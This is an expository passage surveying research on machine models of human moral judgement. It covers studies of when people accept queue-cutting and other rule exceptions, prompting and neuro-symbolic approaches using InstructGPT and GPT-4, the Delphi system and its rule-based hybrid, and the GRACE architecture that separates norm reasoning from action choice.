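A newcomer who has learned that customers queue at a deli must still judge whether a diabetic who urgently needs sugar may go straight to the counter. In survey data used in *When to Make Exceptions* (Jin, Levine and colleagues, 2022), 88% of people accepted this, while only 5% thought that an air passenger could skip the line for a flight leaving in three hours. Arnold and Scheutz left such cases to a clause that limits a norm to "normal" contexts, but gave no procedure for recognising one. The cognitive scientist Sydney Levine and several groups of co-authors have measured when people accept exceptions and built programs to predict their answers. They study what people find acceptable, which may differ from what is right.

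### When people accept queue-cutting

Awad, Levine and colleagues (2022), in *When Is It Acceptable to Break the Rules?*, recruited 407 people online and kept the answers of the 301 who passed an attention check. Each participant read short stories about a line at a deli, a bathroom or an airport security check, with 25 stories in all. In one deli story, a customer has dropped his soup spoon and wants a new one. In another, a technician has come to repair the oven. Participants said whether the person could go ahead without waiting. They also rated, from −50 for "a lot worse off" to +50 for "a lot better off", how this would affect the person cutting in, people at different points in the line, and the line as a whole. Finally, they rated how people would fare if everyone in that situation cut in, a test called universalization that Kant proposed in a famous version.

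The share of people who accepted an exception varied gradually across stories, so no flat rule fits the data. "No cutting" predicts low acceptance everywhere, and "cutting is fine unless you want what the line is for" predicts a sharp split that did not appear. Of all the ratings, universalization correlated most strongly with people's verdicts. Harm to the people waiting also mattered, but the benefit to the person cutting in had no detectable effect, which is surprising because the diabetic's need seems to be the whole reason for letting him through. Perhaps participants took his need into account when they imagined everyone in his situation doing the same. The same people gave the ratings and the verdicts, so someone who already approved of an exception may also have rated its effects more favorably.

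Kwon, Tenenbaum and Levine (2022), in *Flexibility in Moral Cognition*, varied whether waiting in line served a purpose. They made a video game in which eight players collect water. On some maps, only one player at a time can reach the water, so a line gives everyone an equal claim to it. On others, several wells or a long stream can serve everyone at once, so a line is unnecessary. When one player left the line, the 58 participants judged this acceptable in 28% of trials where the line was needed and 89% of trials where it wasn't. The delay the player caused did not fully explain the difference. When all eight players left a line that was needed, acceptance rose to 72%, so people seem to be less strict about a norm that nobody is following.

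Awad and colleagues used their results to build a three-layer network that reasons about cutting in line. The first layer records the place and the reason for cutting, the second holds the ratings, and the third gives the verdict. A path through the ratings represents careful thought, while a direct link from the place to the verdict represents a snap judgement, such as that nobody may cut in line at the airport.

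In the journal version, Awad, Levine and colleagues (2024) report that this network predicts people's answers more accurately than standard machine learning. But in a short summary with the same title, Awad, Levine and colleagues (2025) report that the network and the best standard method both predicted 78.7% of answers in data held back from training.

The network can't read a story, however, so someone has to enter the place, the reason and the ratings. A language model could do this instead.

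### Prompting a language model through the theory

Jin and colleagues used a language model alone to judge exceptions to rules. They assembled 148 scenarios about three rules and treated the majority verdict of US participants as the correct answer. One rule forbids cutting in line, and another forbids interfering with other people's property. In the property scenarios, a stranger asks a man named Hank to do something to his neighbour's property, from painting the mailbox blue to demolishing the house. The stranger either offers him $100 to $1 million or threatens to kill his son.

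The third rule, a summer camp's ban on "cannonballing" into the pool, was new to all participants. In some scenarios the ban protects children's art beside the pool from splashes, and in others it protects their art class from noise. This let the researchers change the rule's purpose without changing its wording. When the purpose was to prevent splashes, only 32% of people accepted a jump by a child who was too small to make much noise but still made a big splash.

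MoralCoT, short for "moral chain of thought", is a prompting method by Jin and colleagues based on contractualism, the view that an act is acceptable if the people it affects would agree to it. In the version used here, people judge an exception by considering, in turn, what the rule is for, whether the exception fits that purpose, and what else anyone stands to gain or lose. MoralCoT turns these steps into a series of questions for InstructGPT, a forerunner of ChatGPT. The program gives the model the scenario and the first question, adds the model's answer to the text, and continues with the next question. At the end it asks whether, taking all this into account, it is OK to break the rule. The theory shapes only the questions, and a single language model answers them all and reaches the verdict without a separate reasoner.

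The prompts raised InstructGPT's F1 score from 53.9 to 64.5. F1 here combines performance on acceptable and unacceptable exceptions, so a program that nearly always gives the same answer scores poorly. Accuracy rose only from 64.4% to 66.1%, and a program that always answered "no" would have reached 60.8%. Refusals of exceptions that people accept made up 98.5% of InstructGPT's mistakes without the prompts and 67% with them.

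InstructGPT also did badly on the question that matters most to the theory, which is whether an action fits the purpose of the rule. Jin and colleagues found that its answers had an F1 score of 36.6, below the 41.5 for random guessing. It judged it unacceptable for children to cannonball even on a day when there was no art class to disturb. In the bathroom scenarios, it seems to have relied heavily on wording, since it tended to give similar verdicts on similar texts, with a correlation of 0.90. Across all the scenarios, the correlation was only 0.19.

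### Letting an explicit model combine the features

Kwon, Tenenbaum and Levine (2024), in *Neuro-Symbolic Models of Human Moral Judgment*, divided the work between two parts. GPT-4 reads a scenario and gives a value for each relevant feature. An explicit model then combines the values into a prediction of how many people will accept the exception. They tried three versions, all with a release of GPT-4 from March 2023:

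1. GPT-4 reads all the scenarios about a rule, lists the features that matter and estimates their values in each scenario. A linear regression finds the weights that best reproduce people's answers.
2. Psychological theory supplies the features, such as whether the art will get ruined. GPT-4 estimates the values and a regression finds the weights.
3. Theory supplies both the features and the formula that combines them, and GPT-4 only estimates the values. No such formula existed for the pool rule, so the researchers kept the regression there.

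For damage to property, the formula in the third version is

$$p = \frac{1}{1+e^{-\gamma(\text{offer}-\beta\,\cdot\,\text{cost})}}$$

where $p$ is the predicted share of people who accept the damage, the offer is what the stranger pays Hank, and the cost is what it would take to undo the damage. Half of people accept when the offer is $\beta$ times the cost, and $\gamma$ determines how quickly acceptance changes on either side of that point. The reasoning is contractualist, because a neighbour would probably agree to a blue mailbox for a share of a million dollars.

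The table gives the results for these older models. The last column shows the average gap between the predicted and actual shares of people who accepted an exception, on a scale from 0 to 1.

| System | F1 | Accuracy | Average gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| InstructGPT | 53.9 | 64.4% | 0.38 |
| InstructGPT with theory prompts | 64.5 | 66.1% | 0.38 |
| GPT-4 | 83.2 | 84.3% | 0.29 |
| GPT-4 with theory prompts | 67.0 | 72.1% | 0.37 |
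| Version 1: GPT-4's features, regression | 83.6 | 83.3% | 0.10 |
| Version 2: theory's features, regression | 84.3 | 84.1% | 0.10 |
| Version 3: theory's features and formula | 84.3 | 84.1% | 0.11 |
| Theory's formula with people's ratings | 88.3 | 88.1% | 0.08 |

The prompts that had helped InstructGPT lowered GPT-4's F1 score by 16 points. An automatic form of step-by-step prompting also lowered it, to 77.1. At least on these scenarios, a stronger model apparently does worse when it has to follow steps set by someone else.

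The hybrids were no better than GPT-4 alone at yes-or-no verdicts. The differences are about a point, whereas GPT-4's F1 score varied by about four points with the wording of the prompt. The two sets of scores may also cover different scenarios. The hybrids' accuracies don't correspond to whole numbers of correct answers out of 148, but they would all correspond to whole numbers out of 126.

The hybrids predicted how many people would accept an exception much better than GPT-4 did, but the comparison favoured them. The regressions learned from the same shares they had to predict, and the paper's main text mentions no scenarios held back for testing. GPT-4 had no such training, and its scores suggest its predictions were close to 0 or 1. If 70% of people accept an exception and GPT-4 answers "yes", it agrees with the majority but is still off by 0.3. A fairer test would ask GPT-4 to estimate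 the percentage.

The explicit model has a clearer advantage in a second experiment. In a story about a lake, a few people can use a powerful new fishing hook without harm, but the fish die out if too many do. The formula compares how everyone fares if nobody uses the hook with how they fare if everyone who wants to use it does. GPT-4 alone matched people's verdicts half the time, no better than chance. With GPT-4's estimates, the formula matched all of them, and its average gap from people's judgments was 0.13, compared with 0.44 for GPT-4 alone. The experiment only varied a few numbers in a single story, so the result may not carry over to other cases.

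GPT-4's estimates of the harm were too accurate for this task. They matched the experimenters' calculations exactly, whereas people expected things to get worse before the number of fishers reached the danger point. When the formula used people's own estimates, its gap fell to 0.06. A machine may therefore need to reproduce people's mistakes to predict what they will accept, though it would do better with the correct numbers when deciding whether to fish.

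### One queue, worked through

For the queue scenarios, Kwon and colleagues used the network by Awad and colleagues. In *Moral flexibility in applying queuing norms can be explained by contractualist principles* (2024), White, Bhui and colleagues give a two-part formula that is easier to follow by hand. They asked people about children lining up for a snack, some of whom have a reason to go to the front.

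The first part measures whether self-interested people would agree to let such a child through because they might need the same favour later:

$$E = \frac{\delta}{1-\delta} - \frac{c_L}{c_H-c_L}\cdot\frac{1}{\alpha(1-\alpha)}$$

Here $c_H$ is the cost of waiting to the child who wants to cut in, $c_L$ is the cost to the others, and $\alpha$ is how common such requests are. $\delta$ is between 0 and 1 and is higher the more people care about future lines. Letting the child cut in is worthwhile if $c_H$ is much larger than $c_L$. The case for it is also stronger if requests are neither very rare nor very common, because the others can expect little in return if requests are rare and hardly move forward if they are common.

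The second part concerns the purpose of the line, which is that whoever pays the cost of waiting gets the reward. Let $s$ be 1 if the child would get a snack by cutting in and 0 if not, $r$ the part of the reward the child already has, and $c$ the part of the wait the child has already done. The predicted share of people who accept is then

$$P = \frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}, \qquad z = w_1E + w_2s + w_3s(r-c).$$

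White and colleagues took the cost of waiting and the frequency from people's ratings. In a hybrid system, GPT-4 would estimate them from the story. Suppose that it rates the cost of waiting at 3 for the child and 1 for the others, and puts the frequency of such requests at 0.27. Suppose also that fitting to earlier judgements gave $\delta = 0.9$, $w_1 = 0.2$, $w_2 = -3$ and $w_3 = -4$. All these numbers are invented. Then

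$$E = 9 - \tfrac{1}{2}\times 5.1 \approx 6.5,$$

which adds about 1.3 to $z$. If the cost and frequency are the same for every child, the other features produce these predictions:

| Why the child wants to go to the front | $s$ | $r$ | $c$ | $z$ | Share who accept |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Needs a napkin | 0 | – | – | 1.3 | 78% |
| Wants a snack and has not waited | 1 | 0 | 0 | −1.7 | 15% |
| Waited, but half the cookies were crushed | 1 | 0.5 | 1 | 0.3 | 57% |
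| Waited, but all the cookies were crushed | 1 | 0 | 1 | 2.3 | 91% |

Giving the last child a new bag breaks the rule against cutting in but serves the rule's purpose, and the formula can represent this because it treats the purpose separately from the rule. With the parameters White and colleagues fitted, the predictions correlated above 0.9 with people's average judgements, though on the same data they used for fitting. In their first study, which had no damaged snacks, the purpose of the line explained the judgements much better than the expected favour did, and the two together explained them best.

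### What the formula adds and what it leaves out

Someone who thinks 57% is wrong can check whether GPT-4's rating of the damage to the cookies is wrong or the formula gives damage too little weight. The weights also stay the same from one child to the next, whereas a language model applied to each story separately might weigh the same factors differently. The formula needs only four fitted numbers, so a few dozen judgements may be enough to set them, and it cannot pick up coincidences of wording as InstructGPT did with the bathroom stories. But people can inspect only the formula, not how GPT-4 arrived at its ratings, such as the 3 it gave for the downside of waiting.

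The formula also leaves out anything that isn't on its list of features. If the child had crushed the cookies herself by sitting on the bag, most people would probably be less willing to let her through, but the prediction would stay at 57% because no variable records fault. White and colleagues name fault as one of the factors that their model omits, along with the wish to stand near friends or away from bullies. GPT-4 receives the whole story and might well detect that the child was to blame, but a hybrid system has no variable in which to record this.

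In the first version by Kwon and colleagues, GPT-4 lists the features itself. It found many of the features psychologists use, and some others. This reduces the dependence on theory, but GPT-4 makes the list from a known set of scenarios, and a machine in a real deli would eventually encounter something new. The language model could flag anything important in a story that the formula can't use, but somebody would then have to decide when a flag should override the formula.

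Kwon and colleagues also point out that most moral questions have no such formula yet, and that it is unclear how a machine should choose the right formula for a new case. A household robot, for example, would have to recognise that it is looking at a queue before this arithmetic could help.

### Newer models and the cost of careful judgement

The explicit model had already lost its advantage on yes-or-no verdicts about exceptions with GPT-4, which is now several generations old. Newer models are unlikely to need more help with these scenarios. The advantage in predicting percentages may have lasted longer, but the published comparison stops at GPT-4.

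Evidence from a related task is less favourable to language models on their own. *Morality is Contextual* (2025) describes tests in which models such as Llama 8B and Qwen 80B judged six kinds of action on a three-way scale. Their answers generally agreed with people's only 44% to 46% of the time. The larger Qwen model was more consistent, and Llama often failed to give one of the three permitted answers. The paper argues for a hybrid that extracts features with a language model and groups contexts by probabilistic clustering. But its tests concern how context affects moral judgement in general, and neither Llama 8B nor Qwen 80B was among the strongest models of its time.

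Judging an exception by working out what everyone would agree to takes time and information, so people usually follow the rule. Wu, Ren and colleagues (2024), in *Resource-rational moral judgment*, varied the stakes in two moral dilemmas and found that people relied less on a general rule and put more effort into reasoning when more was at stake. They found mixed evidence that language models do the same.

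*Resource Rational Contractualism Should Guide AI Alignment* (2025) applies this idea to machines. It proposes that a machine approximate, as well as its time and computing power allow, the principles that people with different values would all endorse after a fair discussion. In a system like that of Kwon and colleagues, a robot might apply the plain rule to an ordinary queue and estimate features only when someone has a serious reason to cut in. It would need a way to recognise a serious reason with little computation, which is again the problem of telling whether a case is normal.

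The proposal also sets a higher standard than the studies of queues and swimming pools can meet. Contractualism is attractive partly because no party imposes its view on the others, whereas these programs learn to predict how many people in a US sample will say yes. White and colleagues found large differences between individuals, which their model treats as random variation. If 57% of people would let the child with the crushed cookies go to the front, the other 43% have not agreed to it, and they may have reasons that the average does not show.

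## Delphi, a learned judge of everyday conduct, and its hybrid version

Unlike the formulas for queues and damaged mailboxes, which each cover one kind of rule, Delphi accepts a description of almost any act. Given "mowing the lawn late at night", it answers "it's rude". The Allen Institute for AI put Delphi online in 2021. Its makers trained it on 1.7 million examples of everyday moral judgements, and later built a hybrid version with moral rules and a solver that looks for contradictions. *Investigating machine moral judgement through the Delphi experiment* (Jiang, Hwang and colleagues, Nature Machine Intelligence, 2025) describes both versions. Sydney Levine, who worked on the studies of exceptions, is a co-author.

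### Three rounds of training

Delphi started as T5, a Google language model with 11 billion parameters (the numbers that training adjusts). Earlier researchers had trained T5 further on common-sense questions, such as how objects behave or how people react to one another, to produce Unicorn. Jiang and colleagues then trained Unicorn on the Commonsense Norm Bank, their collection of judgements.

Delphi was built on Unicorn because judging an act often takes knowledge of how the world works. For example, whether a child may touch an electric socket with a coin depends on what would happen next. The driver at the broken light could have stated the steps in their reasoning, but Unicorn learned its common sense from examples and stores it in its parameters, so nobody can read off the steps that lead from the coin to the shock.

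The common-sense questions also made almost no difference. For *Can Machines Learn Morality?* (2021), an earlier version of the paper, the researchers left them out and trained T5 directly on the Norm Bank. The resulting model told bad acts from all others with 93.3% accuracy, compared with 93.5% for Delphi. T5 may have already learned the relevant knowledge from ordinary text, or most of the judgements may not require it.

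The Norm Bank merges several existing datasets. Most of it comes from Social Chemistry, a collection of rules of thumb that crowdworkers wrote about situations from Reddit forums, an advice column and short stories. One rule is that it is rude to run the blender at 5am. Other parts contain stories with both a moral act and an immoral one, simple cases chosen to avoid controversy, and social media posts that express stereotypes.

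Delphi's 1.7 million training examples come from far fewer separate human judgements. The researchers created additional examples by turning statements into questions, attaching background details, and reversing rules of thumb so that Delphi would learn to disagree with the reversed versions. Social Chemistry contains 292,000 rules of thumb but yielded about 1.45 million of the examples.

For each act, Delphi outputs a short phrase and labels the act positive, negative or discretionary (up to the person). These labels don't correspond exactly to deontic statuses. "Positive" covers both duties and kindnesses that nobody demands, and phrases such as "it's normal" and "it's expected" don't clearly distinguish what is common from what is required. Delphi has no stored norms that a person could look up or edit, because it maps a description directly to a verdict.

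### Agreement with the crowd

Jiang and colleagues report that Delphi matched people's judgements on 92.8% of examples it had not seen in training. This figure is the average of two results. In the 2021 version, three crowdworkers rated whether each of Delphi's answers was plausible, and they accepted 91.2% of its answers about described acts and 94.3% of its answers to statements such as "women cannot be scientists".

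Choosing among the three labels was harder, and Delphi was right 80.4% of the time. In most of its errors it must have confused positive acts with discretionary ones, since accuracy rises to 93.5% when those count as one label. A robot would need that distinction to tell what it must do from what it may do.

The general-purpose language models of the time did worse:

| System | Agreement with people's judgements |
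|---|---|
| GPT-3, no examples in the prompt | 60.2% |
| GPT-3, 30 examples | 82.8% |
| GPT-3.5, no examples | 79.4% |
| GPT-4, no examples | 79.5% |
| Delphi | 92.8% |

This comparison is dated, since its newest model is GPT-4, which OpenAI released in 2023. Part of Delphi's lead also seems to come from having learned what sort of answer counts as correct in the Norm Bank, since GPT-3 with 30 examples beat the much stronger GPT-4 with none. Researchers have since moved on to harder tests than judging described acts, and the NormGym results show that later models still often violate unfamiliar norms when they have to act.

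A more lasting result may be that Delphi needed little data. It reached 86.9% with 0.1% of the training examples, or about 1,400, and the remaining 1.4 million or so added about six points. A language model apparently needs few judgements to give verdicts on short descriptions, although Arnold and Scheutz doubted that anyone could collect enough to cover a broad norm.

Variety in the training data also helped more than quantity. The researchers trained one model only on bare acts such as "speaking" and another on a mixture that included acts in context, such as "speaking loudly in a library". The model trained on the mixture did better, scoring 89.7% against 87.1%, although its training set was one-seventh the size.

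The researchers tested whether Delphi could handle context it had not encountered by writing 259 situations that added details to simple acts. Delphi judged speaking loudly in a library to be rude, but okay if the library is no longer in use and understandable in an earthquake. It also judged it rude if the speaker has lied to others that the library is on fire. Mowing the lawn late at night becomes okay, according to Delphi, "if you live in the middle of nowhere".

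Delphi's accuracy on these situations was 88.7%. The researchers emphasise its 16.1-point lead over GPT-3 prompted with 30 examples, but GPT-3 did better with three examples than with 30, which reduces the lead to 13.3 points. When the researchers added a detail to a simple act, Delphi's verdict always shifted in the same direction as people's, and in 74.5% of cases it also shifted by the right amount.

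Arnold and Scheutz wanted this ability from a learner that grasps the spirit of a norm, and Delphi shows a good deal of it without any rules. But Delphi doesn't output reasons, so someone who asks why the earthquake matters gets no answer they could check or apply to the next case.

### Errors, prejudice and a narrow culture

Visitors to the public demo entered more than four million queries and soon found errors that the tests had missed. According to the Carnegie Council, Delphi judged it reasonable or okay to spend $15, $15,000 or $15 million on Christmas presents for one's children, and objected only at $15 billion. Nautilus reports that it called becoming a robot "bad" but becoming a cyborg "acceptable". Delphi also gave racist, sexist and pro-genocidal verdicts, and within days a disclaimer appeared on the website.

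Delphi also had trouble judging illegal acts. Discover's *Ethical AI Matches Human Judgements in 90 per cent of Moral Dilemmas* quotes the researchers as saying that being in a hurry should never excuse running a red light. A program with written rules would get this right every time, unless someone had listed hurry as an exception. Running the light in an emergency is harder to judge, because people may overlook the offence.

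To measure prejudice, Jiang and colleagues combined 38 rights from the Universal Declaration of Human Rights with 213 social identities, which produced 8,094 statements such as "poor people have the right to own property". They assumed that everyone has all these rights, so they counted every disagreement as bias. Delphi disagreed with 1.3% of the statements overall, but with 6.07% of those about people's wealth or class. It also disagreed relatively often with statements about people from regions in conflict, but never with those about gender or sexual orientation.

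When the researchers changed "have the right" to "should have the right", the error rate fell to 0.2%, so some of the original errors may come from an ambiguity. "Homeless people have the right to own property" can describe how a society treats homeless people or how it ought to treat them, and Delphi seems sometimes to have used the first reading. But even with the new wording, it disagreed with some statements about homeless people and people from North Korea, and those errors are harder to excuse.

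Delphi's judgements also come mainly from educated, white crowdworkers in the United States. It has learned a few foreign customs. For example, it labels greeting someone with a kiss on the cheek as normal in France and rude in Vietnam. But it also labels eating with the left hand in India or Sri Lanka as normal, although many people there find it unclean and offensive.

### Whether predicting opinion amounts to moral judgement

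A more diverse crowd would not satisfy every critic. In *A Word on Machine Ethics* (2021), a response to Delphi, Talat and colleagues assume for the sake of argument that the Norm Bank is a representative sample of people's moral judgements. Such a sample might be useful for descriptive ethics, the study of what people believe to be right. But they argue that a program that generates new judgements from it can't avoid creating and reinforcing norms. In their view, Delphi therefore conflates what people think is right with what is right, whatever its makers intended.

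Jiang and colleagues reply that Delphi is only meant to describe people's moral judgements. They released the Norm Bank without endorsing the judgements in it, and they say that Delphi is not ready to guide anyone's everyday decisions. They cite studies in law, anthropology and psychology that have found moral beliefs shared across many societies, in response to the view that morality is too personal to teach to a machine. They also defend using judgements from the crowd. They argue that researchers who write down principles must choose them using their own values, while a large sample of other people's judgements leaves researchers less discretion.

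The studies of shared beliefs suggest there is something for a machine to learn, but they don't answer the objection that Delphi prescribes. Delphi outputs "you shouldn't", which is different from "most of the people we asked would disapprove". Its predictions of people's opinions have also been used to determine what other systems do. Some researchers have used Delphi to steer agents in text-based games away from harmful actions, and Jiang and colleagues themselves used it to choose the most morally positive sentences for a story.

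This criticism shouldn't extend to every prediction of moral opinion, though. Hadfield and colleagues count predicting disapproval as part of normative competence, and a machine that couldn't do so would constantly offend people. The problem is a machine treating the prediction as its own verdict. Olson, who also criticizes Delphi with an argument from epistemic luck, would have a machine keep its predictions separate from its verdicts.

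### Working from both ends

Jiang and colleagues base their answer to the problem of prejudice on the work of the philosopher John Rawls. In 1951, Rawls proposed collecting many people's judgements about particular cases and looking for the patterns behind them, which is roughly what Delphi does on a large scale. By 1971 he had concluded that ethics must "work from both ends". People should sometimes revise a principle because it gives the wrong result in a clear case, and sometimes give up a widely held belief because it conflicts with a principle of justice. Rawls called this method reflective equilibrium. Delphi supplies only the judgements about cases, so the researchers tried two ways of adding top-down guidance.

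The simpler one, Delphi+, adds training data. The researchers selected 78,131 queries from the public demo, many about gender, race or another social identity, but again left the judgments to crowdworkers, at least three of whom checked Delphi's answer to each query. After the model was trained on these judgments as well as the Norm Bank, its error rate on the human rights statements fell from 1.3% to 0.7%, and on the "should" versions from 0.2% to 0.1%.

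Delphi-Hybrid adds a reasoner. It builds a moral constraint graph, a network of verdicts about one event that shows which of them conflict. The paper illustrates the process with "shooting a bear to save your child":

1. A program splits the event at words such as "to", "because" and "if". This produces "shooting a bear" and "save your child". GPT-3 also rewrites the event in other words, for instance as "defending your child by shooting a bear", and filters discard paraphrases that don't match the original closely enough.
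2. Delphi judges the original event, the paraphrases and the parts separately.
3. COMET, a language model trained on 1.33 million pieces of common-sense knowledge, predicts the event's causes, effects and other implications. For the bear, it infers that the person wanted protection, needed a gun and seems brave. The program then counts words in these inferences that relate to ten moral principles, such as not killing, causing pain or deceiving.
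4. Hand-written rules turn the counts into verdicts. One of them makes an event neutral if it implies protecting life more strongly than killing.
5. Each verdict becomes a node in the graph, and a link joins any two nodes that conflict. They may give different verdicts under the same moral concept (identity), one may break an implication of the other (entailment), or they may be fundamentally opposed (contradiction).
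6. A solver chooses which nodes to keep, and the majority verdict among these is the system's answer.

The principles come from the philosopher Bernard Gert, who tried to describe the moral system that thoughtful people use implicitly. The researchers say that they don't endorse his theory and that other sets of rules would work too.

In the diagram of the bear example, Delphi labels the original event negative, even though elsewhere in the paper it called "killing a bear to save a child" okay. It labels the paraphrase neutral. Four of the five rule nodes are also neutral, and the system concludes that shooting the bear is morally neutral. So the graph corrects a verdict that apparently depended on wording.

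### How the solver chooses

The solver treats the graph as a maximum satisfiability problem, or MAX-SAT, in which the aim is to satisfy as many constraints as possible when they can't all hold. It maximises

$$\sum_i w_i x_i + \sum_{(i,j)\in E} x_{ij}, \qquad x_{ij} \le 2 - x_i - x_j,$$

where every $x$ is 0 or 1. The solver sets $x_i = 1$ to keep node $i$ and earns the node's weight $w_i$. $E$ is the set of conflicts, and $x_{ij}$ can be 1 only if the solver drops at least one of the two conflicting nodes. So it earns one point for each conflict that it removes.

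Delphi's verdicts on the original event and its paraphrases have a weight of 3, while its verdicts on the parts and the verdicts of the rules have a weight of 1. Dropping a node of weight 3 loses three points, so it raises the score only if it removes more than three conflicts. The solver may therefore leave a contradiction in place when removing it would lose more points than it gains.

The paper's full example is "mass genocide for greater good". Some principles appear twice because the program can apply them to the whole event or to one of its parts.

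| Source | What the node covers | Verdict |
|---|---|---|
| Delphi | The original event | Neutral |
| Delphi | Two paraphrases | Both negative |
| Delphi | "Mass genocide" | Negative |
| Delphi | "Achieve a greater good" | Positive |
| Rules | Do not kill, two versions | Both negative |
| Rules | Moral impartiality, two versions | Both negative |
| Rules | Whether the implications are good or bad, two versions | Both negative |

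Delphi's neutral verdict on the original wording conflicts with its verdicts on both paraphrases. Dropping the neutral verdict would gain two points for removing those conflicts but lose the three points for keeping it. Dropping it raises the total score only if it has at least two more conflicts, for example with the rules against killing. The final answer is negative, as it would have been without a solver, since nine of the eleven nodes are negative.

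The graph still helps a person see what went wrong. They can see that the phrase "for greater good" misled Delphi and that slightly different wording would have produced a better answer. They can also change a rule or a weight without retraining the model. But Delphi gives no reasons for the judgments it contributes to the graph. The solver also receives only a label for each node, without Delphi's confidence in it, so an uncertain judgment counts as much as a near-certain one.

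### What the hybrid gained

The researchers tested the hybrid on morally charged queries from the public demo that had been difficult for Delphi. Five crowdworkers judged each query, and their majority verdict counted as correct. The hybrid was 3.7% more accurate than Delphi on these queries and 2.0% less accurate on a sample from the Norm Bank.

The gain is modest, and the choice of queries favoured the hybrid, because almost any sensible change to Delphi's answers would help on questions that Delphi tends to get wrong. The paper also compares Delphi only with the complete hybrid, so the improvement might come mostly from asking Delphi the same question in several ways rather than from the moral rules. Testing a version with paraphrases but no rules would have settled this.

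The loss on ordinary questions isn't surprising either, because much of the Norm Bank concerns manners, and principles about killing and deceiving have little bearing on whether to wear pyjamas to a party. In the notes to the code published for *An Empirical Investigation of Machines' Capabilities for Moral Judgment*, Jiang, Hwang and colleagues call the symbolic mechanism "optional", so a designer could reserve it for serious questions.

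### Inconsistency and shared prejudice

Rawls wanted principles of justice to correct beliefs that are widespread but wrong. A small calculation shows how hard this is for Delphi-Hybrid. Suppose Delphi gives the same prejudiced verdict on an event and two paraphrases, three rule nodes oppose it, and each rule node conflicts with each of Delphi's verdicts. There are then nine conflicts, and the solver can choose between these options:

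| Choice | Weight of nodes kept | Conflicts removed | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Keep Delphi's verdicts, drop the rules | 9 | 9 | 18 |
| Keep the rules, drop Delphi's verdicts | 3 | 9 | 12 |
| Keep everything | 12 | 0 | 12 |

The prejudice prevails because, in this set-up, the rules would need at least ten nodes to outweigh Delphi's three. The hybrid works well when Delphi's verdicts conflict, as with the genocide, because some of them then agree with the rules. It is much less likely to correct a prejudice that appears consistently in Delphi's verdicts. Olson and Forbus avoid this problem by leaving their axioms out of the count.

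A designer could raise the weight of the rules, but the researchers chose the weights that worked best on their development data. If that data used crowd judgements as the correct answers, as the final test did, the crowd also determined how much the rules counted. A hybrid that rightly rejected a prejudice most of the crowdworkers held would lose marks on the final test. The human rights statements would have been a better test because their correct answers don't depend on a vote, but the paper reports results on them only for Delphi and Delphi+.

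Using Gert's theory adds to the problem. It describes the morality that people already share, so it is better suited to catching departures from common opinion than to criticising that opinion. The impartiality rule is the most likely to support such criticism, but the program applies its rules to COMET's inferences, and COMET also learned its common sense from data. If COMET fails to infer that an act wrongs somebody, the program has no basis for applying the rule.

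Some of Delphi's prejudices may not have been widely shared among people. The extra data for Delphi+ also came from crowdworkers, and it roughly halved the errors on human rights. This suggests that people often rejected Delphi's answers when they considered the questions directly, and that the original errors came partly from gaps in the Norm Bank or from T5's training text. Asking people better questions may reduce such errors more than adding rules would.

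*Are You the A-hole?* (2026) gives a solver more power to overrule the crowd. It uses language models to interpret an online community's comments on 600 heavily disputed situations, separating factual claims from judgments of character. A weighted MAX-SAT solver then treats the comments as testimony and looks for a consistent verdict. The system overturned 62% of the verdicts that popularity alone would have produced, generally in favor of stricter ones, and agreed with an independent human evaluation 86% of the time. Evidently, the most popular verdict often isn't the one that fits the comments best. But the solver rejects a comment only if it conflicts with other comments or with the system's constraints, so a prejudice that all the commenters share can still affect the verdict.

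## GRACE, which learns reasons case by case

Delphi judges acts that people describe to it, but a robot or an assistant also has a job to do, so its designers have to decide which part of it should deal with norms. In *Breaking Up with Normatively Monolithic Agency with GRACE*, Jahn, Muskalla and colleagues (2026) propose keeping norms out of the part that does the job. Their design, GRACE ("Governor for Reason-Aligned ContainmEnt"), has one module that works out what is allowed, a second that chooses an action, and a third that checks the choice. The first module learns from an adviser, who objects to particular actions and says why.

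### The flattening problem

An ordinary agent updates its internal state $b$ with each new observation $o$, and its policy $\pi$ turns that state into an action $a$:

$$b_t = u(b_{t-1}, o_t), \qquad a_t = \pi(b_t)$$

For a chatbot, the internal state might be the conversation so far, and for a robot it might be a map. The single function $\pi$ contains everything the agent has learned about how to do its job and what it may do while doing it. Jahn and colleagues call this the flattening problem. It arises whether designers write norms into the reward that an agent maximises or train a language model on written principles, because both methods produce a single policy.

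Suppose a delivery robot never drives across a certain lawn. It may have learned that the lawn is off limits, or only that grass slows it down. If the owner later allows deliveries across the lawn, nobody can tell which part of the policy to change. Jahn and colleagues call this a lack of contestability, because people affected by a decision have nothing specific to challenge. They also argue that a flattened policy hides the grounds for its decisions and tends to fail in unfamiliar situations, and that anyone verifying its norms must test the whole policy at once.

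Arnold and Scheutz made a similar objection to learned rewards, and Jahn and colleagues extend it to every kind of learned policy. Jahn and colleagues want the machine to acquire explicit rules as it goes along, because no set of rules fixed in advance could cover everything that happens in, say, psychotherapy.

### Three modules

GRACE replaces the single policy with three steps:

$$\Phi = \text{Moral}(o_t), \qquad a' = \text{Decision}(\Phi, o_t), \qquad a_t = \text{Guard}(a', \Phi, o_t)$$

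The moral module derives a set $\Phi$ of permitted types of action from the observation. The decision module then proposes the action $a'$ that best serves the agent's goal within those limits. If $a'$ doesn't fit a permitted type, the guard blocks it and may request another action. Each module also has its own memory, which is omitted from the formulas.

Only the moral module has to use explicit, formal reasoning. The decision module can be almost any existing agent, such as a language model or a robot trained by reinforcement learning, and a better one can replace it without changing the norms. The moral module can also send its reasons along with the permitted types. Without these reasons, the agent might keep proposing forbidden actions and never learn what was wrong with them.

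The modules exchange *types* of action because norms are about types. People have a reason to respect privacy, for example, but no norm specifies the exact words a chatbot would have to avoid. GRACE therefore distinguishes three levels. A primitive action is something the agent does directly, such as dialling a number. A macro action is a longer course of events made up of primitive actions and their effects. A macro action type, written $\varphi$, is a description that fits many courses of events, such as "report the risk of harm". Jahn and colleagues cite the philosopher Donald Davidson's point that one movement can fit several descriptions, from "moving one's finger" to "committing murder".

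### Reasons as defaults

A normative reason is a fact that counts for or against doing something. GRACE uses a logic by the philosopher John Horty that represents each reason as a default, a kind of defeasible rule linking a fact to the type of action it supports. When two defaults conflict, a ranking determines which one takes precedence.

Dargasz (2025), in *Integrating Reason-Based Moral Decision-Making in the Reinforcement Learning Architecture*, a master's thesis behind part of GRACE, explains the logic with a delivery robot on a narrow bridge. Someone has fallen into the river and will drown unless the robot helps. Someone else is standing on the bridge, and the robot can't get past without pushing them in. Two defaults apply:

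$$\delta_1:\ \text{person in the water} \Rightarrow \text{rescue}$$

$$\delta_2:\ \text{person on the bridge} \Rightarrow \text{don't push}$$

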